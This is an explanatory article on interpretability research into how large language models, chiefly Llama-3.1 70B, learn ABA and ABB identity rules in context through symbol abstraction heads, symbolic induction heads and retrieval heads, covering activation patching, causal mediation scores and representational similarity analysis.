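# Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads: how language models learn abstract rules from examples

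## The ABA and ABB task, and the parts of a transformer

Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads are two kinds of component that may explain how a large language model learns an abstract rule from a few examples. Both are attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in a text to another. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed them after studying how models complete prompts like this one:

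```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^ ?
```

The answer is "ks", because the third item repeats the first in both finished lines. This pattern is called ABA. If the finished lines were "iac ^ ilege ^ ilege" and "ptest ^ yi ^ yi", the pattern would be ABB and the answer would be "ixe". Both patterns are identity rules, which specify which items are the same but not what the items are. The finished lines are in-context examples, or shots, so this is a 2-shot prompt. The unfinished line is the query example.

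The items are gibberish so that associations between particular words don't help the model. If the last line were "day ^ night ^ ?", a model trained on a lot of English might answer "day" because the two words often appear together, whatever the lines above it contain. "ks" and "ixe" have no such association. Yang and colleagues drew the items at random from each model's vocabulary and made sure that no two examples in a prompt shared one. Choosing at random between the two items in the last line would give the right answer half the time. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, was right 95% of the time with two examples.

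Using random items doesn't rule out all help from training. Ordinary writing is full of repetition, so a trained model may well have learned the ABA and ABB patterns already. But it still has to apply the pattern to items that never appeared together in its training text, and to choose between the two patterns from only two lines.

### A task first built for infants

The design goes back to 1999, when the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues published an experiment on seven-month-old infants in *Science*. Each of 16 infants listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. Some heard only ABA sentences, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li"; the others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti" and "li na na". The infants then heard test sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe", from a loudspeaker hidden behind a flashing light. The experimenters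 timed how long each infant looked towards the light. The infants looked for 9.0 seconds on average when the sentence broke the pattern they had heard and 6.3 seconds when it did not, and 15 of the 16 showed this difference.

Two more experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the first experiment's sentences, the order of voiced and unvoiced consonants partly revealed the pattern, so the second experiment used syllables without this cue. Infants could also have told ABB from ABA just by noticing an immediate repetition such as "ti ti", which only ABB sentences contain. In the third experiment, Marcus and his colleagues therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain a repetition, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

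They took this as evidence that the mind uses variables. A learner that tracks only how often one word follows another cannot tell the test patterns apart when every word is new, because all the relevant probabilities are zero. They also simulated a simple recurrent network, an early type of neural network for sequences. It failed because it adjusted its connections separately for each word, so what it learned about "ga" did not carry over to "wo". They concluded that infants must have a second mechanism, besides statistical learning, that represents relations such as "the first item is the same as the third" for any item. Critics replied that looking times could not settle the question, since a statistical learner with some powerful way of generalising might behave the same.

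The finding now looks doubtful. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, say that dozens of studies have reproduced or extended it, but their own attempt, a preprint covering 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, found no significant difference in looking times. Their Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence of no effect. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, had already failed to reproduce the finding in a closer replication, which tested 96 infants in four laboratories with the original recordings and procedure. It is hard to tell how much these results reflect infants' abilities and how much they reflect the use of looking times to measure them. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review a decade of such projects and warn that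 infant research methods have limits that larger samples alone cannot overcome.

The problems with the infant data matter little for language models. The argument from new items applies to any learner, and researchers can read a model's answer directly instead of inferring it from looking times. They can also alter a model's parts one at a time, which they can't do with infants.

### The prompt inside the model

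A language model works on tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks in its fixed vocabulary. The running prompt has 16 tokens, counting the "^" separators and the line breaks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, in which each layer adds to these vectors rather than replacing them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After any layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position.

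A transformer layer consists of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a set of attention heads. The MLP processes each position separately, and only the attention heads move information between positions. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, for a total of 5,120.

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much position *t* should take from position *s*, it multiplies the query at *t* with the key at *s* (an inner product, large when the two vectors point the same way). A function called softmax then turns these scores into weights that are positive and add up to one. The head sums the value vectors with those weights and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*:

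```
weight(t, s) = softmax over s of ( query_t · key_s / √d )
update at t  = W_O × sum over s of ( weight(t, s) × value_s )
```

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and W_O is a learned matrix that converts the head's output back to the size of the residual stream. In the models discussed here, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the head copies information from the values at those positions. Since the three vectors come from separate learned matrices, a head can match on one property of a token and copy a different one.

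The model's prediction comes from the final position, which in the running prompt is the "^" after "ixe". Before the first layer, the vector there encodes a "^" and nothing about "ks", "ixe" or the two lines above, so that information has to arrive through attention.

### Why a standard induction head cannot solve it

Researchers already knew of one way a transformer can continue a pattern from its prompt, the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and it raises the probability that this token comes next (copying). If A B occurred earlier and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely.

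Take the sequence "ks ixe yi ks". The next token, if the sequence repeats, is "ixe", and two heads in different layers cooperate to predict it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head works at every position, attending one place back and copying what it finds there. At "ixe", it adds the information "the token before me was ks" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "ks" forms a query that encodes "ks". The key at "ixe" now encodes the preceding token, also "ks". The two match, and the head gives "ixe" most of its attention.
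3. The value vector at "ixe" encodes "ixe" itself. The head copies it to the final position, and the model predicts "ixe".

The first step is necessary. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that the token to be copied and the second occurrence of its predecessor initially share no information, so one layer of attention has nothing to match on. They trained a small two-layer transformer and identified the mechanism from its weights. The first layer attends to the previous position, and the second matches on what the first has fetched. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant that produces the same behaviour by copying the position of the earlier "ks" and then shifting attention one place forward.

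When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, the models lost almost all in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as Yin and Steinhardt (2025) explain in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence. More recently, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that ablating induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance, but its accuracy dropped severely.

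An induction head can handle random tokens, because its rule works for any A and B and doesn't rely on a table of familiar pairs. But the rule only works when something recurs, and in the ABA task the items of the query example have never appeared before. At the final position the current token is "^", which has five earlier copies in the prompt. The tokens that followed them are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe". The first four belong to other examples and are wrong under either rule. The fifth, "ixe", would be right under ABB, but the examples here follow ABA. The correct answer, "ks", is not among them because it came after a line break. Matching on a longer stretch does not help either, because "ixe ^" has no earlier copy.

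Words like "the" or "New" may have many different successors on a single page of ordinary text, and "^" is an extreme case of the same difficulty. In ordinary text, context can often settle which earlier occurrence is relevant. In the ABA prompt, an earlier "^" is relevant only because of its position in the pattern. The final "^" is in the same position as the second "^" of each finished line, which was followed by a repeat of that line's first item. Copying the repeated item itself, such as "iac" or "ptest", would not help. The model needs to carry over the fact that the item repeated the first one.

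In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. One of them handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right type. A model can learn from ordinary English text that June resembles July, but "ks" and "ptest" share no meaning. They share only their place in the pattern, and a head could match them on that only if an earlier layer had already written it into the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues raised the possibility that an induction head might behave more abstractly when it works on the abstract output of earlier layers.

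### Variables, fillers, binding and indirection

Yang and colleagues describe such an output using four ideas from the study of symbol systems, which include programming languages and, according to some theories, the human mind.

An abstract **variable** is an internal representation of a role that stays the same whichever token plays the role. In the running prompt, A is the role of "iac" in the first line, of "ptest" in the second and of "ks" in the third. If the model has a variable A in this sense, some part of its activity should be alike at all three tokens, however different the tokens are. The token that a variable stands for in a given line is its **filler**. (Yang and colleagues call it the "value", which invites confusion with the value vectors of attention.)

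A model might not need variables for this task. Every line has the same layout, so a model could in principle count places and copy the first item for ABA or the second for ABB. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the model works out a token's variable partly from position, using both which other item in the example the token matches and where that other item appears.

**Binding** is the link between a variable and its filler within one prompt. The model has to represent that A goes with "ks" in the last line and with "iac" in the first. The model's weights can't store these pairings, because the next prompt will pair A with some other token. Yang and colleagues assume that the model binds by addition, so that the residual stream at "ks" contains both a vector for the token and a vector for the variable A. They take the idea from Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models track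 which attribute belongs to which entity by adding a kind of index vector to both.

**Indirection** means using a variable as a pointer to content stored elsewhere. A spreadsheet formula that refers to cell B2 works this way, because it contains the cell's address rather than the number in the cell. In the running example, a model using indirection would first represent at the final position that the next item is A, without yet representing which token that is. It would then use A to find the place in the last line that carries the same variable, and retrieve "ks" from there.

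Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn the items of each example into variables, based on which items are the same. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the final position use the variables in the finished examples to predict the next variable. In late layers, retrieval heads look up the item that this variable stands for in the query example, and the model outputs "ks".

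## How variables and tokens are told apart inside the model

If Yang and colleagues are right about binding, the residual stream at "ptest" combines the token with its variable, A. The two always occur together within a single prompt, so looking at the activity won't separate them. They therefore built pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable or only in the token. They then moved pieces of the model's activity from one prompt to the other and checked how the answer changed.

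### Patching

This technique is known as activation patching, or patching for short. An activation is any vector that the model computes on the way to its answer, such as the output of one attention head at one position. Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such techniques to non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts and three runs:

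1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position insert the activation saved from the Eiffel Tower run. All later layers then work with the replacement.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activation carried information about the landmark; otherwise, that information was somewhere else.

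The choice of prompts determines what information the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the Colosseum prompt is in English, concerns a particular landmark, and states a location. Patching from an Italian version would show where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would show where it represents the landmark. Ablation, which removes an activation, is less selective because it disturbs the model if the activation matters for any of these facts.

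### Two pairs of prompts

In the first pair the rule differs, but the correct answer is the same. Each prompt is labelled with its rule and its answer:

```
ABA/ks                    ABB/ks
iac ^ ilege ^ iac         ilege ^ iac ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest        yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^ ?              ixe ^ ks ^ ?
```

In the abstract condition, the two prompts differ only in the order of the first two items on each line. The third items are "iac" and "ptest" and the answer is "ks" in both prompts, but these tokens have the variable A in the ABA/ks prompt and the variable B in the ABB/ks prompt.

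Suppose we patch the activations at "iac" and "ptest" from ABB/ks into ABA/ks. If they carry the variable, the patch marks the finished lines as ending in B, and the model should complete the last line with B as well. The B item of that line in ABA/ks is "ixe", so the answer should change from "ks" to "ixe". If the activations carry only the token, the answer should stay "ks", because both prompts have the same tokens at these positions. Similarly, if we patch the final "^", an activation that represents "the next item is B" should change the answer to "ixe", while one that already represents "ks" should leave it unchanged.

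"ixe" is not the correct answer to either prompt. A patch at the third items can't carry "ixe" over from the other prompt, because those positions come before the last line and can't attend to it. So if the model outputs "ixe" after the patch, it must have taken it from the last line of the ABA/ks prompt.

In the second pair the rule is the same, and only the two items of the last line trade places. This is the token condition:

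```
ABA/ks                    ABA/ixe
iac ^ ilege ^ iac         iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest        ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^ ?              ixe ^ ks ^ ?
```

The next variable is A in both prompts, but A stands for "ks" in one and "ixe" in the other. This time, Yang and colleagues patch only the final position. If the patched activation represents A, the answer stays "ks", because the model still has to look up A in the last line of its own prompt. If the activation represents the retrieved token, the answer changes to "ixe". Their conference slides summarise the two conditions as "same token, different symbols/rules" and "same rule, different tokens".

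| Patch into ABA/ks | Answer if the activation carries the variable | Answer if it carries the token |
|---|---|---|
| from ABB/ks (abstract condition) | ixe | ks |
| from ABA/ixe (token condition) | ks | ixe |

Yang and colleagues also ran both conditions with an ABB prompt receiving the patch, and averaged the results. Averaging matters at the final position, where simple copying could be mistaken for a variable. For example, a head might always copy the first item of the current line, whatever the rule. In the ABB/ks prompt it copies "ixe", so patching it into ABA/ks favours "ixe", just as a variable would. In the opposite direction, a variable would again favour "ixe", but patching this head favours "ks". If the head copies equally strongly in both prompts, the two effects cancel in the average.

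In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used the abstract condition on small models they had trained and ran into a related problem. Their prompts had no separators, so the last token differed between the two versions. They found an effect at that position but did not treat it as clear evidence of a rule, and relied instead on the effect at the third item. The Llama prompts avoid this problem because they all end in "^".

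### The causal mediation score

Patching one component rarely changes the answer outright, so Yang and colleagues measured how far it moves the model's preference. They used logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before softmax turns them into probabilities. The causal mediation score is:

```
s = ( f(c1*)[y*] − f(c1*)[y] ) − ( f(c1)[y*] − f(c1)[y] )
```

- *c1* is the prompt that receives the patch, run normally, and *c1\** is the same prompt run with the patch.
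- *f(c)[t]* is the logit for token *t* at the end of run *c*.
- *y* is the correct answer to *c1*, which is "ks" in the example.
- *y\** is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch, which is "ixe".

The first bracket is the logit of "ixe" minus the logit of "ks" after the patch, and the second bracket is the same difference before the patch. In an invented example, "ks" has a logit of 18 and "ixe" has 15 before the patch, so the difference is 15 − 18 = −3. After the patch, "ks" has 16 and "ixe" has 17, so the difference is 17 − 16 = 1. The score is 1 − (−3) = 4. Before the patch, "ks" was about 20 times as likely as "ixe", and after it, "ixe" is about 2.7 times as likely as "ks".

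A score of zero means that the patch did not change this preference, and a negative score means that it strengthened the original answer. A positive score does not necessarily mean that the answer changed. For example, with a starting gap of 3, a score of 1 would still leave "ks" ahead.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for this kind of exploratory work. The logit difference is roughly the sum of each component's contribution, so a small contribution shows up as a small change. Accuracy would miss that contribution unless it changed the model's answer. Probabilities distort its size, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also stays the same when a component raises the logits of "ks" and "ixe" equally.

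But they also warn that a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose the patch disrupts the later layers, and the logit for "ks" drops from 18 to 15.5 while "ixe" stays at 15. The score is 2.5, even though the patch did nothing to promote "ixe". They advise checking the two logits separately, whereas Yang and colleagues report only the combined score. General damage is unlikely to explain all of Yang and colleagues' results, since it should produce similar scores in both conditions, and the scores peak at different layers. For a single head with a low score, though, it is hard to know whether the patch promoted the new answer or only weakened the old one.

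The score also has no fixed maximum. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, divides a patch's effect by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so a score of 1 means the patch carried over the whole difference. This would not work in the abstract condition, because both unpatched runs favour "ks" and the divisor would be close to zero.

### Separating real effects from chance

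Each analysis patched 200 prompts, half ABA and half ABB. Yang and colleagues started with a coarse search. At each layer and position, they replaced the combined output of the attention heads and the MLP and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Then they patched individual heads at the positions where their hypothesis predicted an effect.

Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so some will get a positive average score by luck. If no head had an effect and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 256 would still pass. Yang and colleagues used permutation testing to account for this, which uses the data to work out how large a score can get by luck.

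Each prompt pair has two logit differences, one before the patch and one after. If the patch does nothing, it shouldn't matter which one we label "before", so each shuffle swaps each pair's labels with a 50% chance. In the invented example, swapping −3 and 1 changes the score from 4 to −4. The average shuffled score over many pairs stays close to zero, and the spread of these averages across shuffles shows how far an average can stray by chance. A head with a real effect has mostly positive scores before shuffling, so its true average is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.

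Yang and colleagues repeated the shuffle 5,000 times and set the threshold so that there was less than a 5% chance of even one head exceeding it in the shuffled data. This controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The method is strict but simple to apply. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper on the same problem across many points in a scan, explains that a false positive occurs somewhere exactly when the largest score exceeds the threshold. The threshold can therefore be set from the distribution of the largest score alone.

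The test only guards against chance results. It doesn't distinguish a shifted variable from a damaged computation, and a head with a tiny effect can pass if the effect is consistent across prompts.

### Where the effects appear

The coarse search of Llama-3.1 70B produced a score for each of the model's 80 layers at each position in the prompt. In the abstract condition, effects appeared in the early layers, mostly at the third items of the finished lines ("iac" and "ptest"), and in the middle layers at the final "^". In the token condition, the effect appeared in later layers, again at the final "^". The largest scores were about 1.5 in the abstract condition and about 5 in the token condition.

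The early effect is the most striking because the tokens at those positions are identical in the two prompts. Something in the early layers must distinguish "iac" as a repeat of the first item from "iac" as a repeat of the second, and the model must use that distinction later when it completes a line made of other tokens. In the middle layers, the distinction also affects the answer at the final position, whereas the token condition has an effect only in later layers. The three-stage hypothesis predicts this order, with the variable before the token.

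Each patch replaced only what a layer adds and left earlier contributions in place, so a high score marks a layer that writes relevant information but doesn't show where the layer got it. When a middle-layer output from the ABB/ks prompt is patched into the ABA/ks prompt, all the layers before it have already processed ABB. The patch would therefore have the same effect whether the information came from the early heads or by some other route. Path patching can test such connections because it isolates the effect of a particular pathway between components (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Yang and colleagues instead patched whole layers and heads, and they infer the connections from which positions the heads attend to and what their queries, keys and values represent.

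### What the comparison misses

Patching only finds components that behave differently on the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It will miss components that detect a political leader or make the answer a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

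In both the ABA and ABB prompts, the model has to recognise that "^" separates items, that a line break ends an example, and that the last line is unfinished. It may also need to recognise that the answer should be one of the two items already in that line. A component that does any of this equally under both rules has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing and its score is zero, even if the model would do badly without it. The heads that pass the test are therefore the ones that handle the difference between the rules, and the full mechanism for solving the task may include other components.

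Redundancy can also hide components. If several heads write the variable A at "ptest", patching one leaves the others unchanged, and the later layers receive a mixture of A and B. Each head then gets a low score even if the group is essential. Some models also have backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head was still detectable but looked much less important than it was.

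It is also unclear what the patch carries. In these prompts, changing the third item from A to B changes the rule of the whole line from ABA to ABB. An activation that represented "this line follows ABB", or just "this line contains an immediate repetition", could push the answer towards "ixe" in the same way as the variable B. Marcus and his colleagues also had to rule out immediate repetition as an explanation in their experiments with infants.

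### Comparing activity across different tokens

The two prompts in the abstract condition also share all their tokens, so patching doesn't test whether the model's representation of A at "ptest" resembles its representation of A at "iac", as it should if A is a variable. The model might represent "ptest, repeated after a gap" and "iac, repeated after a gap" differently, and both representations could still pass the patching test.

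Yang and colleagues addressed this with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works for brain activity. Researchers record a brain region's response to each of a set of stimuli and calculate how far apart every pair of responses is. The resulting table shows which differences between stimuli the responses reflect strongly and which they reflect weakly. The researchers then compare this table with one predicted by a theory of what the region represents.

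For a language model, the stimuli are prompts and the responses are activations. Yang and colleagues made four prompts from each set of tokens. Three of them are the ones used for patching, and the fourth completes the set, so that each variable occurs with each answer:

| Prompt | First line | Last line | Next variable | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA/ks | iac ^ ilege ^ iac | ks ^ ixe ^ | A | ks |
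| ABA/ixe | iac ^ ilege ^ iac | ixe ^ ks ^ | A | ixe |
| ABB/ks | ilege ^ iac ^ iac | ixe ^ ks ^ | B | ks |
| ABB/ixe | ilege ^ iac ^ iac | ks ^ ixe ^ | B | ixe |

They did this for 40 randomly chosen token sets, which gave 160 prompts and 12,720 pairs of prompts. For each pair, they measured how similar a head's activations were at a given position.

If a head's output at the final position represents the next variable, its output for ABA/ks should be equally similar to its output for every ABA prompt made from the other 39 token sets, such as ABA/ixe. With the A prompts listed first and the B prompts after them, the table would have two large blocks of high similarity. If the output represents the answer token, the output for ABA/ks should instead be similar to the one for ABB/ks, which has the same answer, and different from nearly all the others. The table would then show little similarity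 outside three thin diagonal bands. One runs down the middle, where each prompt is compared with itself, and the other two mark the pairs that share an answer but differ in variable.

Yang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the measured table and each predicted one, excluding comparisons of a prompt with itself. A head's activations can match both patterns to some degree, so a head doesn't have to be classed as only "variable" or only "token". These correlations can't show whether the model uses the information in the activations, so patching is used to test that.

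The two methods are not entirely independent, because the similarity analysis included only heads that had passed the patching test. Those heads were selected for responding to the difference between ABA and ABB, so their outputs will probably differ somewhat between the two kinds of prompt. The new evidence is how similar a head's outputs are across prompts with no items in common. By this measure, the outputs of the early and middle heads fit the variable pattern better, while those of the late heads fit the token pattern better.

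## Symbol abstraction heads: from tokens to variables

The hypothesis about the early heads comes from the Abstractor, a transformer module designed to pass on only the relations between items in a sequence. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, where they argued that ordinary attention mixes up what the items are with how they relate to each other. Two of its designers, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen, later worked with Yang on the language-model study.

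### Attention without the tokens

Take the line "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and ignore the separators, so that it has three items. Ordinary self-attention and the Abstractor's version, relational cross-attention, both use queries and keys to work out how much weight item *i* gives to item *j*. The difference lies in what the weights multiply:

```
self-attention:              output_i = sum over j of ( weight(i, j) × value(x_j) )
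relational cross-attention:  output_i = sum over j of ( weight(i, j) × s_j )
```

Self-attention takes the value from the item *x_j* itself, whereas relational cross-attention uses *s_j*, a separate learned vector that Altabaa and colleagues call a symbol. A symbol identifies an item without describing it. They compare it to the *x* in *y* = *x*², which refers to a number without specifying which one, and to a pointer in a computer program. Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe the simplest scheme in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), where symbols refer to items by position. The first item of any sequence gets *s₁*, the second *s₂* and the third *s₃*.

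Suppose that an item matches only identical items, including itself. In the ABA line, the third item then gives a weight of 0.5 to the first item and 0.5 to itself. In the ABB line "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", it gives 0.5 to the second item and 0.5 to itself. If the values in self-attention encode only the token, the outputs at the third item are:

| | ABA line | ABB line |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | "iac" | "iac" |
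| Relational cross-attention | 0.5 *s₁* + 0.5 *s₃* | 0.5 *s₂* + 0.5 *s₃* |

Self-attention finds the match but copies the matching token, which is "iac" under both rules. Relational cross-attention keeps the location of the match and drops the token, so replacing "iac" with "ptest" and "ilege" with "yi" would not change its output under either rule.

The output contains only relations, because the tokens influence it only through the weights. For example, if each symbol has a 1 in its own slot and zeros elsewhere, the output for the ABA line is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is the list of weights. Altabaa and colleagues prove that one such layer without softmax, followed by an MLP, can approximate any continuous function of an item's relations to the others.

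In one of their experiments, models learned to sort sequences of ten random objects according to a hidden order. The Abstractor needed far fewer training examples than either a standard transformer or a control model that differed only in using ordinary attention where the Abstractor used relational cross-attention. The comparison with the control is more informative because it isolates the effect of keeping object features out of the values. Training first on 3,000 sequences with a partly reshuffled order also helped the Abstractor learn the original order faster, but it did not help the transformer.

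These results are about how much data a model needs. Altabaa and colleagues accept that a transformer can learn relational tasks if it is trained on enough examples, and large language models are trained on a huge number. Yang and colleagues propose that some heads in these models learn to do roughly what the Abstractor does by design.

### How an ordinary head could do the same

An ordinary head can work like relational cross-attention only if its queries and keys encode the token and its values encode the item's position in its line but not the token. The architecture doesn't force values to exclude the token, but the value matrix can learn to extract position information from the residual stream and ignore token information.

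With such values, a head would process the third item of "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" as follows:

1. The query at the third item encodes "iac".
2. The key at the first item also encodes "iac", so the two match. The key at the second item encodes "ilege" and does not.
3. The value at the first item encodes "first in this line".
4. The head copies this value to the third item. The residual stream there now contains the token "iac" together with "same as the first", which is the variable A.

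In the ABB line "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the query still encodes "iac", but the matching key is now at the second item. The value there encodes "second in this line", so the head outputs "same as the second", the variable B. The third item is "iac" in both lines, and only the position of its earlier copy differs. This would explain why patching the third items pushes the model towards the other rule's answer.

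The position has to be relative to the line. In the full prompt, "iac" is token 1 and "ptest" is token 7, although both come first in their lines. If the values encoded 1 and 7, the head would produce different outputs for two lines that follow the same rule. Some earlier computation must therefore determine each item's position in its line, perhaps by attending to the last line break. Yang and colleagues do not identify this computation.

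Distance would also separate the rules, because the repeated item comes four tokens after its first copy in ABA and two tokens after it in ABB. Altabaa and colleagues describe a variant of their module whose symbols encode relative positions. A single ordinary head can't put the distance in its values, because it computes each value independently of the later position that will use it. Two specialised heads could still encode the distance if one matched four tokens back, the other matched two tokens back, and each wrote its own fixed vector. The heads' patching scores on the two rules correlate at only 0.49, so some specialisation is possible, but the published analyses don't test for this arrangement.

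*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) studies small models trained on sequences that follow abstract templates. It uses a similar term, "abstraction head", for whatever mechanism allows a two-layer model to learn a template and continue it. The symbol abstraction heads of Yang and colleagues have a more specific function, which leads to predictions about where they attend and what their vectors contain.

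### Where the heads attend

If the steps above are right, the third item should attend to the first item in ABA lines and to the second in ABB lines. Yang and colleagues checked this on 1,378 prompts for each rule, all of which Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly. They averaged the attention weights of the heads that passed the patching test, giving more influence to heads with higher scores. The average pattern largely matched the prediction for both rules. Li and Webb found the same pattern in three heads of a small transformer that they trained on a version of the task.

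This result also counts against one simpler explanation of the patching results, that the heads only detect immediate repetition. Such a head would respond to ABB lines, but we would not expect it to attend back to the first item in ABA lines.

The matching item appears to get only around a fifth of the attention on average, though, since the colour scale of the published plot ends at 0.2. This average may combine a few sharply focused heads with others that hardly follow the pattern. Some of the remaining attention probably goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that comes before the prompt and is left out of the plot. Heads in language models often attend to this token when no other token is relevant.

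The pattern was also sharper in the second line than in the first. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads benefit from in-context learning, but the four steps don't predict the difference, because matching "ptest" with "ptest" requires nothing from the line above. If anything, the match should be harder in the second line, where more earlier tokens compete for attention. The first line may make the layout clear, so that earlier layers can mark the places in the second line more reliably. Or the first repetition may make the model more sensitive to later ones. Patching only the first line and measuring the attention in the second might help distinguish these explanations.

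### What the queries, keys and values contain

Yang and colleagues applied representational similarity analysis to each of the vectors that a head computes. They compared queries and outputs at the third items, where the head is supposed to do its matching and writing. They compared keys and values at the first two items, where the match should be. The figures below show how closely the measured similarities followed each predicted pattern:

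| Vector | Measured at | Correlation with variable pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | third item | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Keys | first two items | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Values | first two items | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Outputs | third item | 0.56 | 0.24 |

They summarise the queries as mainly representing tokens, the keys as a mixture, and the values as mainly representing variables. The queries and values fit the hypothesis reasonably well. It is less clear whether the keys do, because their figures are close to those of the values, while under the hypothesis they should represent the token.

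Part of the explanation may be that the two columns are not directly comparable. Of the 12,720 pairs of prompts, about half share a variable at the third item, but only 240, or less than 2%, share the token there. The token pattern therefore predicts high similarity in very few cells of the table, and any variation among the other 98% lowers the correlation. Shared tokens are similarly rare at the first two items. A correlation of 0.22 could come from keys that identify their tokens well enough for a match. A query also responds to only some aspects of a key, so the token could determine the match even if most of the key encodes something else.

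The queries also share a large component. In the published plot, even queries for different tokens have similarities of roughly 0.8 or more. The shared part might encode something like "this is a third item, so look for a copy", but no experiment has tested this. The queries correlate with the variable too, at 0.30, which the simple account doesn't predict. If symbol abstraction heads occur in several layers, the earlier ones would add the variable to the residual stream, and it could then show up in the later ones' queries.

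A more serious difficulty is that, for the keys and values, "variable" may mean only position in the line. In both ABA and ABB, the first item is always A and the second is always B, so at these two positions a pattern based on variables is identical to one based on position. A value that encodes "first in this line" would fit the variable pattern perfectly without representing A in any other sense. The hypothesis predicts such values, so the result supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the values contain anything more abstract than position.

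The analysis of the outputs is a more demanding test because the third item is always in the same position, so its position cannot distinguish A from B. The output has to reflect either the position of the earlier copy or some other difference between the rules.

### How the first two items get their variables

The matching mechanism explains only the third item. When the model reaches "iac" and "ilege" in the first line, neither has an earlier copy. In the query example, "ks" and "ixe" have no other copy in the prompt. But the rest of the proposed circuit needs "ks" to carry A and "ixe" to carry B, because the retrieval heads are supposed to find the answer by its variable. Yang and colleagues' diagram of their hypothesis shows these labels on all the items, including the last two.

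The model most likely assigns variables by position. It can mark "ks" as A because it comes first in its line and "ixe" as B because it comes second, without needing a match. Symbol abstraction heads would then copy the mark from an earlier item to its repetition. This fits the similarity results for the keys and values, but it is an inference that the patching experiments can't confirm. In the abstract condition, the first item of a line is A and the second is B in both prompts, so patching either one changes the token but not the variable, and can't show where the variable came from.

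The reading also requires the mark for "first in this line" to be compatible with the mark for "same as the first". Otherwise, a prediction based on the third items of the finished lines would not help the model find "ks" at the start of the last one. The two marks might be the same vector, or later heads might translate between them. The similarity analysis compares third items with each other and the first two items with each other, but not third items with the first two. A direct way to find out would be to train a classifier to tell A from B at the third items and test it on the first two.

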